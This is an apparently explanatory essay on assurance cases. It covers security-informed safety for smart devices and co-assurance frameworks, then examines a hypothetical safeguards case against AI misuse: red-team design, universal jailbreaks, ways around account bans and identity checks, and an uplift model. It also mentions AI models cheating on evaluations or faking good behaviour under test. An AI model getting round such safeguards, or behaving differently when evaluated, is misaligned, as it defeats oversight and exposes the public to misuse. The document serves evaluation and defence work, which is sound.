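The buyer of an off-the-shelf device has less freedom, because the design is already finished and the supplier has much of the evidence. Netkachova and Bloomfield examined this problem with their Adelard colleagues Butler and Guerra in *Integrating Security Within the Safety Demonstration of a Smart Device*. A smart device, such as a radiation monitor or turbine governor, contains a microprocessor, and its users can configure it to a limited extent but can't reprogram it.

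Adelard's existing safety justification had three parts. Assessors show that the device has the properties it needs, such as accuracy and timing. They look for vulnerabilities, such as an unhandled division by zero. They also check compliance with standards, which the paper leaves aside.

The first addition is an explicit attacker model, for which the Adelard team gives an example of a scale with five levels:

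- **Level A** attackers have no access to the system. They include unskilled people who run attack programs that others have written.
- **Level B** attackers have physical access, like an engineer who plugs in a maintenance console without authorisation. They may not know that they are taking part in an attack.
- **Level C** attackers have a basic understanding of security engineering, and use public information and standard tools for the industry.
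- **Level D** attackers are experts who can obtain similar equipment for trials, use proprietary information and influence knowledgeable insiders.
- **Level E** attackers are experts who can also develop new tools, build large test beds and coordinate several attacks.

Government agencies are expected to advise on the appropriate level. With a scale like this, an assessor can make a claim that others can check, for example that a device in a locked room withstands attackers up to level C.

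The team also adds confidentiality claims, as in the 2013 case. It extends them to the assessment itself because a capable attacker could benefit from knowing which techniques the assessors used. A disadvantage of a joint argument is that fewer people may be allowed to read the safety case once it includes the security material.

Much of the evidence could come from work that British assessors already do. They analyse the device's code without running it, and could extend this analysis to more kinds of security flaw. They also audit the supplier's processes and facilities in detail, which gives them privileged information they could use to judge the integrity of the supply chain.

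If the device isn't sufficiently protected by its own features, the plant usually has to protect it through configuration, location and monitoring. The assessors must record these measures as conditions of use and pass them on to whoever installs the device. Otherwise a later team might move the device to an open corridor without realising that the case depended on a locked door.

Netkachova, Bloomfield and their colleagues suggest countering tampering aimed at a single site with anonymous or randomised purchasing, so that suppliers don't know where a device will go. Assessors could also examine the actual devices delivered, although the team says this would need new methods to be affordable. Digital signatures could help show that nobody has changed the code along the way.

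The paper also gives a scheme for resolving conflicts between safety requirements and security policy. When the threat is low and there is no serious safety problem, it's fairly easy to satisfy both. When the threat is high, security may take priority, for example by restricting access, and the safety analysis must show that the extra work for operators is acceptable. When safety takes priority, the plant may relax its security policy, but the security analysis must show that other measures cover the threat in the meantime.

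When both the threat and the safety problem are serious, the paper describes the situation as very uncertain and suggests that staff may need a manual way to override the security policy. A joint argument seems most valuable here, because an attacker might cause an emergency precisely so that staff use the override, and neither the safety team nor the security team is likely to deal with that properly alone.

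The paper concludes that the British framework has the components it needs, but that assessment, regulation and device design would all have to change significantly. It doesn't present a completed case for a particular device, so it is better evidence of what a joint assessment must cover than of how well one works.

### Separate arguments with fixed meeting points

The best argument for keeping safety and security separate is that each has its own methods, standards and specialists, and few people are competent to judge both, so a merged argument could end up with no qualified reviewer. Johnson (2021) points to a shortage of qualified security staff and to misunderstandings caused by the lack of a shared philosophy, for example the tension between openness and keeping a design secret to protect it.

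Johnson (2020), in *Assuring Safety and Security*, a doctoral thesis at the University of York, proposes independent co-assurance. The two disciplines remain separate, but exchange the information they need at agreed synchronisation points. Johnson's Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF) has a technical part with five steps, which the thesis applies to an insulin pump:

1. Establish the goals, the shared terms and the synchronisation points.
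2. Model the assurance process in each discipline.
3. Model the assurance argument in each discipline.
4. Link the products of the two disciplines, for example by connecting a path of attack to the hazard that it could cause.
5. Update the model.

For the car brakes, the teams might agree to meet after the security engineers have chosen their controls but before anyone builds them. The safety engineers would ask how much delay each control adds. In the fourth step, the teams would link the 20-millisecond check to the claim about response time and see the conflict while they could still choose a faster check.

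Alongside the safety and security arguments, Johnson's framework adds a technical argument about the risks that arise when safety and security interact. It also adds a confidence argument about the people and organisations doing the work, since unclear responsibilities can undermine good technical analysis.

The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British-based network of safety engineers from different industries, uses SSAF in its guidance, *Through-Life Co-Assurance of System Safety & Cyber Security* (2025). The club's working group on security-informed safety wrote the guidance because engineers had plenty of principles but little advice on how to structure a joint argument. The club's newsletter, *Safety Systems* (2025), describes it as the group's first guidance.

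The guidance extends the technical principles in a code of practice from the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), and uses SSAF to develop a co-assurance case. Vankeirsbilck's *Co-assuring Security and Safety during Software Development* sets out several of the IET's principles, including that safety and security assessments should inform each other. To achieve this, engineers choose techniques that suit the stage of the project, identify where the assessments interact, and state how confident they are in the results. One sign of good practice is that Hazop results feed into the security analysis.

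According to SCSC's *Security Informed Safety Working Group*, the guidance explains how to align safety and security activities over a project's life. In 2025 the group was still developing a second document, whose subjects included trade-offs between safety and security risks. Johnson describes the difficulty of such trade-offs as "comparing apples and oranges". The pump's password lock raised the same problem, and a meeting between the safety and security teams won't produce the missing figures for attacks.

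Johnson's case studies only partially evaluate SSAF. They suggest that it has some use in modelling the relationships between the disciplines and in finding organisational gaps. That is encouraging, but the studies don't show that teams using SSAF catch more of the dangerous conflicts than a single team would.

### How much to combine

Independent co-assurance works only if each team knows what to ask the other. If the safety engineers ask for a list of threats but not for the delays that the security controls introduce, they can still miss the problem with the brakes. With a single argument, the same reviewer sees both the safety and security claims, but still has to notice that they conflict.

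A British defence trial shows that shared tools don't guarantee this. *Cyber Security Advisory* (2025) describes software that the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) commissioned to combine safety, security and human-factors analysis. The supplier spent about a week using it to write requirements for a software plug-in connected with drone deliveries, including 23 safety and human-factors requirements and 8 security requirements. When Dstl compared the document with points it had set in advance, coverage was 69% for equipment, 50% for training and zero for doctrine.

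Some requirements apparently went unnoticed because several people were working in the tool at the same time. The supplier had little time and limited access to defence expertise, so the trial is better evidence of the difficulty of the work than of the limits of integration. The joint analysis also found needs outside the plug-in, such as a way for the drone to detect false GPS signals. The advisory recommends passing these on to the teams responsible for the wider system.

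On this evidence, the specialist analyses can reasonably stay separate. But a claim that either an accident or an attack could make false, such as the one about the brakes' response time, belongs in a shared argument, with one person responsible for it. Some standards now provide for joint cases. For example, ISO's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2025) gives requirements and guidance for assurance cases that cover both safety and security. Manufacturers and healthcare providers can use these cases to exchange information about risks.

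### Arguments that age at different speeds

*From Safety Cases to Security Cases* (Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly, 2017) concludes that the differences between safety and security affect how people should create security cases, but don't appear insurmountable. One difference that a joint argument has to address is that engineers can't inspect what an attacker knows the way they can inspect a metal part for fatigue. Someone may already have found a flaw and kept it secret. When others learn of it, the security claim can fail for every copy of a device at once.

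Netkachova, Bloomfield and their colleagues illustrate this with cryptographic hash functions, which software uses to check that data has not changed. These functions weaken over the years as attackers improve, while a safety system in a nuclear plant may be designed to last decades. They therefore cite the principle that a system's security should not depend on anything that is hard to change. An AI developer that has to re-evaluate its safeguards can often update them on its own servers, but a plant may have to wait for a shutdown before anyone can reach the device.

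Updating the device can also create new safety risks, and justifying the update's safety may take longer than the security problem allows. The Adelard team suggests staged maintenance and, where feasible, a mixture of different devices, so that one flaw or bad update doesn't affect them all. BSI (2025), a guide from the British Standards Institution, lists assumptions with indicators that engineers can measure and test. Such an indicator could show that part of a plant's safety case is out of date.

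Heavily merged claims take more work to maintain when they age faster. In the coffee-cup case, if someone found a new way to open packages without leaving a trace, both specialists would have to review the merged claim, which also covers moisture and pressure. With separate claims, the security engineers could revise their part more quickly, but someone would still have to check that the new packaging keeps the cups dry.

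## A model safeguards case for an AI assistant

In February 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published five principles for evaluating misuse safeguards. In May it published an example safety case, which its researchers wrote with colleagues at MIT and two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and MATS. The developer and its assistant are hypothetical, and the paper contains no red-team results for real safeguards. The example is useful because it spells out the claims that a real developer would have to support.

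### The five principles

*Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* arranges the principles as a sequence of steps for the developer:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, including which threat actors they have to stop and what the developer is assuming.
2. Describe the safeguards.
3. Collect evidence that they are good enough.
4. Plan how to reassess them regularly after release.
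5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirements and will go on doing so.

The first step is to turn rules for users into requirements on the system. A usage policy might forbid using the model for cyber attacks, but an attacker will ignore it. The matching requirement is that the safeguards prevent users from carrying out such attacks with the model, and a red team can try to show that they don't.

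For the second step, AISI sorts safeguards into three kinds. System safeguards stop people who have access to the model from getting harmful behaviour out of it, access safeguards keep threat actors from using it at all, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. The principles don't cover security against theft of the model.

Evidence for the third step can come from red teaming, automated attacks, or running the safeguards on existing datasets. A dataset is easy to reuse, but it contains only attacks already written down, so a good score is weak evidence that the safeguards will stop whatever a determined person tries next. AISI wants outsiders either to gather some of the evidence or to check what the developer has gathered. It also sees value in showing the final justification to outside reviewers, and perhaps publishing a redacted version.

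A template turns the principles into a list of concrete questions. AISI expected to update both documents as the field advanced, but its list of red-team publications up to November 2026 includes no newer edition of either.

The five steps don't specify how strong the safeguards have to be. A developer could follow them all and report that its testers needed 30 hours to find a jailbreak, and nobody would know whether 30 hours was enough. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI asks which metrics developers should use and what thresholds they can set for a given level of risk. AISI stresses that its example case is only one possible answer.

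### The threshold and the attacker

In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Joshua Clymer, Jonah Weinbaum, Robert Kirk and three co-authors imagine a developer whose assistant could, without safeguards, give meaningful help along one pathway to large-scale harm. Capability tests have confirmed this, so the developer can't use an inability argument. Instead, it tries to show that the safeguards reduce the risk to about the level of a less capable model with no safeguards.

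To make that claim precise, the developer converts the risk levels in its safety policy, such as "low" and "high", into numbers. These might measure expected deaths per year or financial damage. One of the numbers becomes the threshold, T. The safeguards case doesn't specify the value of T or the type of harm.

The attacker is a novice, or "lone wolf", with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available. A misuse attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm through the pathway in question.

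These limits make the evaluation manageable, because a developer can hire people at least as capable as a lone novice and give them similar resources. But the limits exclude experts, organised groups, anyone with a larger budget, and quick attacks. The paper acknowledges that such a case is hard to make when a few requests are enough to cause significant harm, and it leaves open how to handle threats that develop too fast for the developer to respond.

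The hypothetical developer has all three kinds of safeguards. Its system safeguards are refusal training and two classifiers, one that reads each request and another that reads the request and answer together. Both classifiers block harmful content immediately and log the incident. Its access safeguards are identity checks and account bans, and it reports the worst cases to the authorities after a person has reviewed them. For maintenance, the developer pays for reports of jailbreaks and updates its models every 24 hours to stop the jailbreaks it has learned about.

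### The claim tree

The tree below gives the authors' claims in simpler words, with the evidence they offer for each. (Their numbering has no C2.2.1.1.)

- **C0.** With its safeguards, the assistant does not increase risk in a class of harms, X, above the threshold.
  - **C1.** The assistant can raise risk in that class above the threshold only through one pathway, Y. *Expert judgement only*, based on capability tests.
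  - **C2.** If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the assistant will not pose a risk above the threshold through pathway Y.
    - **C2.1.** The developer will correct the deployment within a month of finding that the risk is too high. *Evidence:* its own policies.
    - **C2.2.** The safeguard evaluations give a cautious upper estimate of risk for the coming month.
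      - **C2.2.1.** The main red-team evaluation is cautious.
        - **C2.2.1.2.** The test requests are representative of what users would ask. *Expert judgement only.*
        - **C2.2.1.3.** Apart from account bans, the tested safeguards are a cautious substitute for the deployed ones. *Evidence:* they differ only in how often the developer patches jailbreaks, and experts judge that this is a cautious change.
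        - **C2.2.1.4.** Red-team members are on average more competent than novices, with comparable resources and strong incentives. *Evidence:* how the developer hires, pays and equips them.
        - **C2.2.1.5.** The model behaves in the evaluation as it will in deployment. *Evidence:* arguments that the alternatives are implausible.
      - **C2.2.2.** The estimate of the time that bans cost an attacker is cautious. *Evidence:* a second red team, with an expert adjustment for illegal methods.
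      - **C2.2.3.** The calculation that turns test results into risk is cautious. *Expert judgement only.*
      - **C2.2.4.** The calculation also gives an upper limit on the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail. *Expert judgement only.*
    - **C2.3.** The current estimate is below the threshold. *Evidence:* the authors say this follows from the definition of the threshold.
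  - **C3.** The safeguards will stay in place or improve. *Evidence:* the developer's commitments, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be both able and motivated to remove them.

Eleven of these claims have no numbered claims beneath them, and four of the eleven rest on expert judgement alone. The paper doesn't specify whether the experts are independent of the developer. The tree also doesn't include an outside review as evidence, although AISI's principles recommend one.

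The safeguards case depends heavily on an inability claim, C1, which holds that the assistant is dangerous through pathway Y but too weak to matter anywhere else. In the paper's summary, C1 also limits the danger to novices. If experts could get significant help from the assistant too, the developer would be testing its safeguards against the wrong attacker. AISI reports that AI systems are now up to 90% better than human experts at helping troubleshoot laboratory experiments, and it isn't obvious that such a system would help only beginners.

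C2.1 and C3 rely largely on promises. A written policy is good evidence of what a developer intends, but weaker evidence of what it will do when restricting a popular product would be expensive. The authors recommend practice drills before release, which would at least show whether staff can fix the safeguards in time. C3 also assumes that nobody steals the model, which a real developer would need to support with a separate security argument.

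C2.2.1.5 concerns the model's own conduct. The authors argue that the assistant is unlikely to have goals that would lead it to help novices cause mass harm, and that anyone able to corrupt its training data would have no plausible reason to give it such goals. They add that models did not appear able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That was in 2025, so a developer would need fresh evidence for a newer model. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations. Cheating on a test is different from faking good behaviour, but it is another reason not to assume that a model behaves the same way outside an evaluation.

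Under C2.3, a real case would have to give the developer's own estimate as a number, because defining the threshold doesn't show whether the estimate is below it. The red team's results enter the argument here. Most of the other claims under C2 are reasons to trust the number.

### From harmful requests to a curve

AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so asking whether a jailbreak exists would not distinguish one system from another. The effort needed varies much more, and for some types of harmful request AISI found that it differed 40-fold between two models released six months apart. The example evaluation therefore measures how long people take to get past the safeguards and how much they obtain in that time.

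Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests. The set should cover each stage of the pathway, in the same proportions as a malicious user's requests would. The team that builds the safeguards doesn't see the set, because it might otherwise tune the safeguards to those requests.

Some requests may be too dangerous to show to a red team. The developer can use safer substitutes if it can justify them, for example by showing that it trained the safeguards just as thoroughly on the real pathway as on the substitute.

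The red team then tries to get the assistant to fulfil the requests. Its members can enter anything they like and take the requests in any order, so they can begin with the easiest. A real attacker would need the answers in a useful order and couldn't skip a difficult stage. The testers can also use whatever a novice could, including the internet, other AI models, a cash budget and jailbreaks for sale on black markets. They know at least as much about the safeguards as a novice would.

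The testers are contractors and members of the public. The developer hires contractors for their record in evading safeguards, and pays them a flat wage plus a bonus for increasing the estimated risk. It drops those who do much worse than the rest, to discourage the others from losing interest. Contractors should not own shares in the company, because they might profit from failing to find a problem that would delay a release. Members of the public take part through a bounty programme, which pays them only for the requests they fulfil.

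Testers submit the relevant parts of the assistant's output for grading. A score of 0 means the output is no help, and 1 means it is as helpful as the answer from the same model without safeguards. For this comparison, the developer uses a version trained to answer every request.

Comparing the assistant with the unguarded model is a better test of the safeguards than counting refusals. A jailbroken assistant may stop refusing but give a vague or confused answer, which would count as a complete failure of the safeguards if refusals were the only measure.

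Clymer, Weinbaum and their co-authors consider several ways to run the grading. In the most realistic version, testers don't know the right answers and receive a heavy penalty for each wrong submission, much as a novice would lose time by acting on bad information. In the most cautious version, testers know the answers in advance and can easily tell when the assistant is wrong.

The example case falls between these. Testers don't know the answers, but they can submit repeatedly without penalty, limited to perhaps one submission every five minutes, and they see their score each time. A real attacker wouldn't get that feedback. The same testers will eventually get requests they have already fulfilled, so the assumption that they don't know the answers becomes less realistic.

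Many of these choices favour the red team, so the result is more likely to overstate the risk than understate it. The paper acknowledges that an overly cautious evaluation may be "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

For each tester, the developer plots the time spent evading the safeguards against the number of requests fulfilled. Suppose a tester needs ten hours to get the first request fulfilled by each of two assistants. With the first assistant, every further request takes another ten hours, so 20 requests take 200 hours. With the second, the tester has found a universal jailbreak and gets the other 19 requests fulfilled in an hour. Despite the same time to first success, the first assistant would delay an attacker by five working weeks and the second by less than two working days.

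The developer then adjusts the curves to account for safeguards that it tested separately, combines the curves and extends the trend beyond the range it tested. The result goes into an uplift model, which estimates how much of the risk the delay removes. Because it is hard to extend the trend reliably, the paper recommends continuing the evaluation throughout the deployment.

### Why account bans need a separate test

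In deployment, the developer temporarily suspends the accounts of users who repeatedly make suspicious requests. If they continue, the developer warns them and then bans them. A red team working under the same rules would spend less time looking for jailbreaks, and its results would be more erratic.

So in the main evaluation, instead of banning testers, the system tells them when it would have banned them and adds time to their totals. The added time still gives testers a reason to avoid detection.

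A separate red team works out how much time to add by looking for ways around the identity checks that make it hard for a banned person to open another account. The developer needs to do this only once for each set of checks, and existing studies may already contain the answer.

Suppose a tester takes 20 hours to fulfil a set of requests and would have been banned three times. If the second team finds that it takes 20 hours to get a working account after a ban, the bans add 60 hours and the total is 80. If a novice could actually do it in one hour, the total would be 23, which is more than two-thirds lower even though the jailbreak results are the same.

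Measuring only time leaves out some of the benefit of account enforcement. A person who fears being reported to the police might give up altogether, but the example case does not count this effect, which makes its estimate more cautious.

Bans also depend on detection, so a jailbreak that gets past the classifiers without raising suspicion leads to no ban and adds no time. The main evaluation captures this because it counts the bans each tester would have received. A developer that instead added a fixed number of hours for bans would be treating two related safeguards as independent.

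*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that most evaluations focus largely on the model's own safeguards and don't cover the whole system, including access controls and monitoring after release. Separate tests of bans would fill part of that gap.

### Are the requests representative?

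The choice of requests can greatly change the result. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that AISI's team took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow category of biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies, who also co-authored the example case, attributes the difference to the effort companies have put into guarding against that kind of biological misuse. If the experts overlook part of a pathway when they write the requests, the people building the safeguards may have overlooked it too, and the gap won't show up in the curve.

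Part of the reply is that testers can word their requests however they like. This covers an attacker who gets the same information by asking an innocent-looking question, but it doesn't help if a whole topic is missing from the set.

For harms with too many routes to list, the paper suggests choosing tasks that are particularly easy or particularly close to legitimate work. If users can't jailbreak the assistant for those, they probably can't for other tasks in the category. The paper would accept either empirical evidence or expert judgement for the choice. Given the thirtyfold difference within a single model, it would be safer to insist on empirical evidence. A developer could give the red team a sample of the omitted tasks and check that they are harder.

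### Can a paid team match the public?

C2.2.1.4 compares individual testers with individual novices. But a novice can use a jailbreak that someone else has found and shared.

Suppose that 50 testers work independently and each has a 1% chance per month of finding a universal jailbreak. The chance that at least one of them succeeds in a given month is about 40%. If 100,000 members of the public are also looking, each with only a hundredth of a tester's chance, somebody will almost certainly find one, because the public outnumbers the testers by 2,000 to one.

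In the safety case, safeguards may become less effective after release for this reason, so the developer keeps the red team working and lets it look for jailbreaks online and on black markets, as a novice might. The bounty programme also brings some of the public into the red team. The team then doesn't have to be better than everyone else at finding jailbreaks, as long as it learns about each new one as soon as novices do. The developer would also buy jailbreaks if their price fell below what a novice might spend.

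This works less well for jailbreaks that circulate privately, and a bounty programme depends on people being willing to report what they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thought new bounty programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic could be useful. But *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) argues that researchers still have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about jailbreaks. If so, a developer may not learn of flaws that researchers would have been happy to report.

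Automated tools could also undermine the comparison between testers and novices. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A novice with such a tool might do better than a skilled tester without one, so the red team would need to keep up with the tools as well as individual jailbreaks.

### Do the tested safeguards match the deployed ones?

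C2.2.1.3 plays a role in the assistant's safety case similar to that of the supply-chain claim in the infusion pump's. Apart from account bans, the hypothetical developer changes only how often it patches jailbreaks for the test.

In deployment, the developer patches jailbreaks every 24 hours. A tester who found a universal jailbreak could use it to get the whole set of requests fulfilled before the next patch. The authors expect that a real novice would benefit from only a few answers a day, because the rest of the attempt takes time, and might lose the jailbreak before getting much further. In the test, therefore, the developer patches after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

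More frequent patching makes the tested safeguards stronger, which seems to make the test less cautious. The justification is an expert judgement that a novice wouldn't benefit from more than three answers a day. If that is right, a novice gets at most three useful answers between patches, just as a tester does. If a novice could use ten a day, a jailbreak that gave the tester three answers might give the novice ten, and the evaluation would understate the risk.

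The developer also has to know about a jailbreak before patching it. In deployment, it relies on its output classifiers, public reports and the bounty programme to find jailbreaks. In the test, people hand in successful answers for grading. If the developer patches every jailbreak it learns about from these answers, it is using information that a secretive attacker would never provide. In a fairer test, the developer would patch only the jailbreaks it could have discovered in deployment.

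The example has one assistant with one set of safeguards, but companies often deploy several versions. GovAI recommends reporting on safeguards separately for each major deployment configuration, because the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms or for different groups of users. A developer that offered trusted access to vetted researchers would need further evidence for that version, including evidence about who could get access and what they could do with it.

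Evidence can also become outdated even if the configuration stays the same. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a review of 112 studies, found that many safety cases don't specify how independent, comprehensive or recent their evidence is, even though red teaming is common. The example case handles recency well because the red team keeps working after release.

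### What testers can't legally try

Some ways round an identity check are crimes. A tester can't use a stolen identity, for instance, but someone planning mass harm may be willing to. Paying the second red team more wouldn't solve this.

The paper's solution is to have experts adjust the estimate for illegal methods. In its example, bans account for three-quarters of the 80 hours of total effort, so a mistake in this adjustment could matter more than anything the main red team measured. Records of how banned users return would be better evidence. Without them, a developer could assume that bans add almost no time and check whether the risk would stay below the threshold with only the 20 hours from the main evaluation.

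## Turning red-team effort into a risk estimate

The red team in the example case produces a curve showing how long people take to get harmful requests past the safeguards. The curve alone doesn't show how much the delay reduces risk. If evading the safeguards takes an attacker 80 hours, that may deter most attackers or hardly any, depending on how long they are willing to work.

If getting past the safeguards takes more time than the assistant would save, an attacker gains nothing by using it. For less clear-cut results, *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* provides an uplift model. The model combines the red team's measurements with expert estimates of how attackers behave to estimate the expected damage the assistant adds each year.

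### The uplift model

The model compares three scenarios: no assistant ("none"), an assistant without safeguards ("pre", for pre-mitigation) and the same assistant with safeguards ("post"). It uses these quantities:

- *a* is the expected number of attempts per year.
- *D* is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- *T* is the time an attacker is willing to spend on an attempt. It varies from one attacker to another, and f(t) is its probability density. (The paper also uses T for the risk threshold, which is a separate quantity.)
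- p_none(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if the attacker spends time t on it without an assistant.
- p_pre(t) is the chance of success after the same time with the unguarded assistant.
- p_post(t) is the chance of success after the same time with the guarded assistant.
- *Q* is the number of harmful requests per day that a novice makes to the unguarded assistant.
- E(r) is the total time it takes to get r requests past the safeguards, including any time added for account bans. It also varies between attackers.

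Threat experts estimate *a*, *D*, *T* and p_none, and they use capability tests to estimate p_pre and *Q*. The red team supplies E(r), and the developer calculates p_post from all of these values.

The risk in a scenario is the expected damage per year:

R(none) = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R(post) = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

The integrals run from zero to infinity and average the chance of success over attackers with different amounts of patience. Uplift is the difference between the two risks:

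U = R(post) − R(none)

The first of these formulas corrects an error in the published paper, which prints p_pre where the definitions require p_none. As printed, the equation gives the risk from the unguarded assistant instead of the risk with no assistant. Any safeguards that slowed attackers down would then produce a negative uplift, as if releasing the assistant had reduced the risk.

The last equation connects the red team's results to the success curve:

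p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes r requests at a rate of Q per day needs r/Q days with the unguarded assistant. With safeguards, the same requests take an extra E(r) days but give the attacker the same chance of success. The safeguards therefore slow the rise in the attacker's chance of success over time without lowering the level it eventually reaches.

Suppose a novice needs 180 answers and asks for three a day, which takes 60 days with an assistant without safeguards. If getting each request past the safeguards takes an average of 5 hours and 20 minutes, evasion adds 960 hours, or 120 eight-hour days, and the whole attempt takes 180 days.

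### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make 10 attempts a year, and each success causes 1,000 units of damage. An attempt has a 1% chance of success once the attacker has spent enough time on it, and no chance before that. If every attacker persisted for long enough, the risk would be 10 × 1,000 × 0.01, or 100 units a year. The actual risk is 100 units a year multiplied by the share of attackers who persist that long.

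| Scenario | Time needed | Attackers who persist | Risk per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 240 days | 2% | 2 | none |
| Unguarded assistant | 60 days | 40% | 40 | 38 |
| Guarded assistant | 180 days | 5% | 5 | 3 |

The safeguards reduce uplift from 38 units to 3, even though a determined attacker can still get every answer. The guarded assistant still saves the attacker 60 days compared with no assistant. If the safeguards added more than 180 days, the formula would give a negative uplift, but in practice the attacker would stop using the assistant and the uplift would be zero.

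The red team's work supports the figure of 180 days, but the 5% is an expert judgement about how patient attackers are. Changing only that percentage has a large effect:

| Attackers who persist for 180 days | Risk with safeguards | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 3 | 1 |
| 5% | 5 | 3 |
| 10% | 10 | 8 |
| 20% | 20 | 18 |

A developer with a threshold of 5 units could release the assistant if 5% of attackers persist, but not if 8% do. Serious attempts at mass harm are rare, so it's hard to see what evidence would let experts tell those two figures apart. Anthropic declined to quantify catastrophic risk in its 2025 report on safeguards against weapons misuse.

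The uplift also depends on the baseline. If 4% of attackers would persist for 240 days without an assistant, instead of 2%, the uplift from the guarded assistant falls from 3 units to 1. The total risk is still 5 units, but more of it would exist without the assistant.

Errors in *a* and *D* matter less for some purposes. Doubling either one doubles every risk in the example. That could push the assistant over a fixed risk threshold, but the safeguards would still remove about 92% of the uplift. The model is therefore better suited to comparing two sets of safeguards than to showing that either set is good enough.

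The developer can also misjudge the risk by using only the average of the red team's measurements. Suppose half of attackers find a working jailbreak online and lose no time, while the safeguards delay the other half by 240 days. The average delay is still 120 days. But the first half need only 60 days, and 40% of them persist that long. The second half are better off working without the assistant, which takes 240 days, and 2% of them persist that long. The overall risk is 21 units and the uplift is 19, more than six times the original result. The paper treats E(r) as a random variable, which allows for such differences, but its equation for the success curve doesn't show how to average over them.

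The same model can represent defences outside the assistant. Measures that help society withstand an attack reduce *D* or its chances of success. For example, if better emergency planning halved the damage, the guarded assistant's uplift would fall from 3 units to 1.5.

### Responding to a universal jailbreak

A risk estimate made before release may not last, so the developer in the example follows three policies:

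1. Before release, it evaluates the assistant's capabilities and safeguards, and releases the assistant only if the estimated risk is below the threshold.
2. After release, it keeps evaluating the safeguards.
3. If an evaluation predicts that risk will exceed the threshold, it corrects the problem within a month, by improving the safeguards or, in an extreme case, by restricting access.

The choice of one month is arbitrary. To check whether one month is fast enough, the paper simulates many deployments in which attackers start at random times. At a chosen moment, a universal jailbreak appears, and from then on the assistant behaves as if it had no safeguards. Attackers partway through an attempt keep their progress and continue at the faster pace. In the worked example, someone 90 days into a 180-day attempt is halfway there if progress is steady. After the jailbreak, the second half takes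 30 days instead of 90.

In the published simulation, risk rises quickly after the jailbreak appears and then levels off at a higher rate. It crosses the threshold after three months, so a one-month response is fast enough under those settings. That month starts only when an evaluation reveals the problem, which leaves about two months to detect the jailbreak. If attackers keep it private for longer, the developer may respond too late.

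Other settings can give a much shorter margin. In the worked example, if the share of attackers still at work falls by the same proportion each day between day 60 and day 180, about 14% last 120 days. An attacker who started 90 days before the jailbreak finishes 30 days after it, having spent 120 days in all. Because 14% of attackers last that long, the annual risk has by then reached about 14 units and the uplift about 12. If the threshold were 10, a developer that took a month to respond would be too late.

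The simulation assumes that every safeguard fails at once. This is a cautious assumption, since account bans might still slow some people down. The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, which is less cautious because a well-publicised jailbreak might attract people who would not otherwise have tried.

The paper's pseudo-code also appears to count an attacker's earlier progress twice, so a 0.4% chance of success when the jailbreak appears would immediately become 0.8%. If the program behind the published graph does the same, it overstates the risk after the jailbreak, and the true margin under those settings is longer than three months.

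Restricting access stops attackers only if they still need the assistant. The developer can't take back answers the assistant has already given, so restricting access works best against attacks that require help over a long period.

### Where the assumptions fail

The uplift model makes six assumptions. The authors accept that some are false, but say that a developer can make all of them cautious.

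1. **Attackers succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on the attempt.** This excludes any attack that takes hours or days.
2. **A fixed number of attempts occurs each year, spread evenly.** The number could rise if the assistant encourages more people to try, or if attackers automate their work.
3. **Each attempt is independent.** One attacker may publish a method that helps others. Alternatively, the first attack may prompt its victims to fix the weakness, so that later attempts fail.
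4. **The assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt requires.** It might also help an attacker choose a more valuable target, which would increase *D*.
5. **Attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded assistant.** A real attacker could look for a route that needs fewer blocked answers, or take the difficult requests to another company's model.
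6. **Attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing useful from more.** This is plausible for someone who has to do physical work between questions, but not for a program that can use each answer immediately.

The first and sixth assumptions fail most clearly for fast harms. If an attack takes two days, a response that takes a month is useless, and even the example developer's daily patching may come too late.

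Harms that need only a few requests are a problem because the safeguards have few requests to delay. In the worked example, the safeguards add 120 days because the attacker has to get past them 180 times. If three answers were enough, the same average delay per request would add only 16 hours, or two working days. Anyone willing to spend two weeks on an attack would probably accept that delay.

Many cyberattacks are fast, need few requests, or both. A person can write a fraudulent email in minutes and send it to thousands of people. The uplift model fits better when a novice must spend months learning to break into a well-defended network, but AI systems can now do much of that work themselves. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that no AI model completed before 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which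 Anthropic released in April 2026, completed it in six of ten attempts in the more recent of two evaluations.

In such an attack, the person's patience matters much less. Anterola and colleagues point out that when attacks run at machine speed, their number may depend more on what the AI can do than on how many people want to attack. That undermines the second assumption as well.

If a developer tried to correct for this by assuming a very large number of very short attempts, the delays caused by safeguards would do little to reduce the estimated risk, because almost every attacker would persist for a short attempt. A safety case for fast harms needs evidence that the safeguards block dangerous requests altogether, or that the developer detects attackers before they cause damage.

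### Later estimates of biological risk

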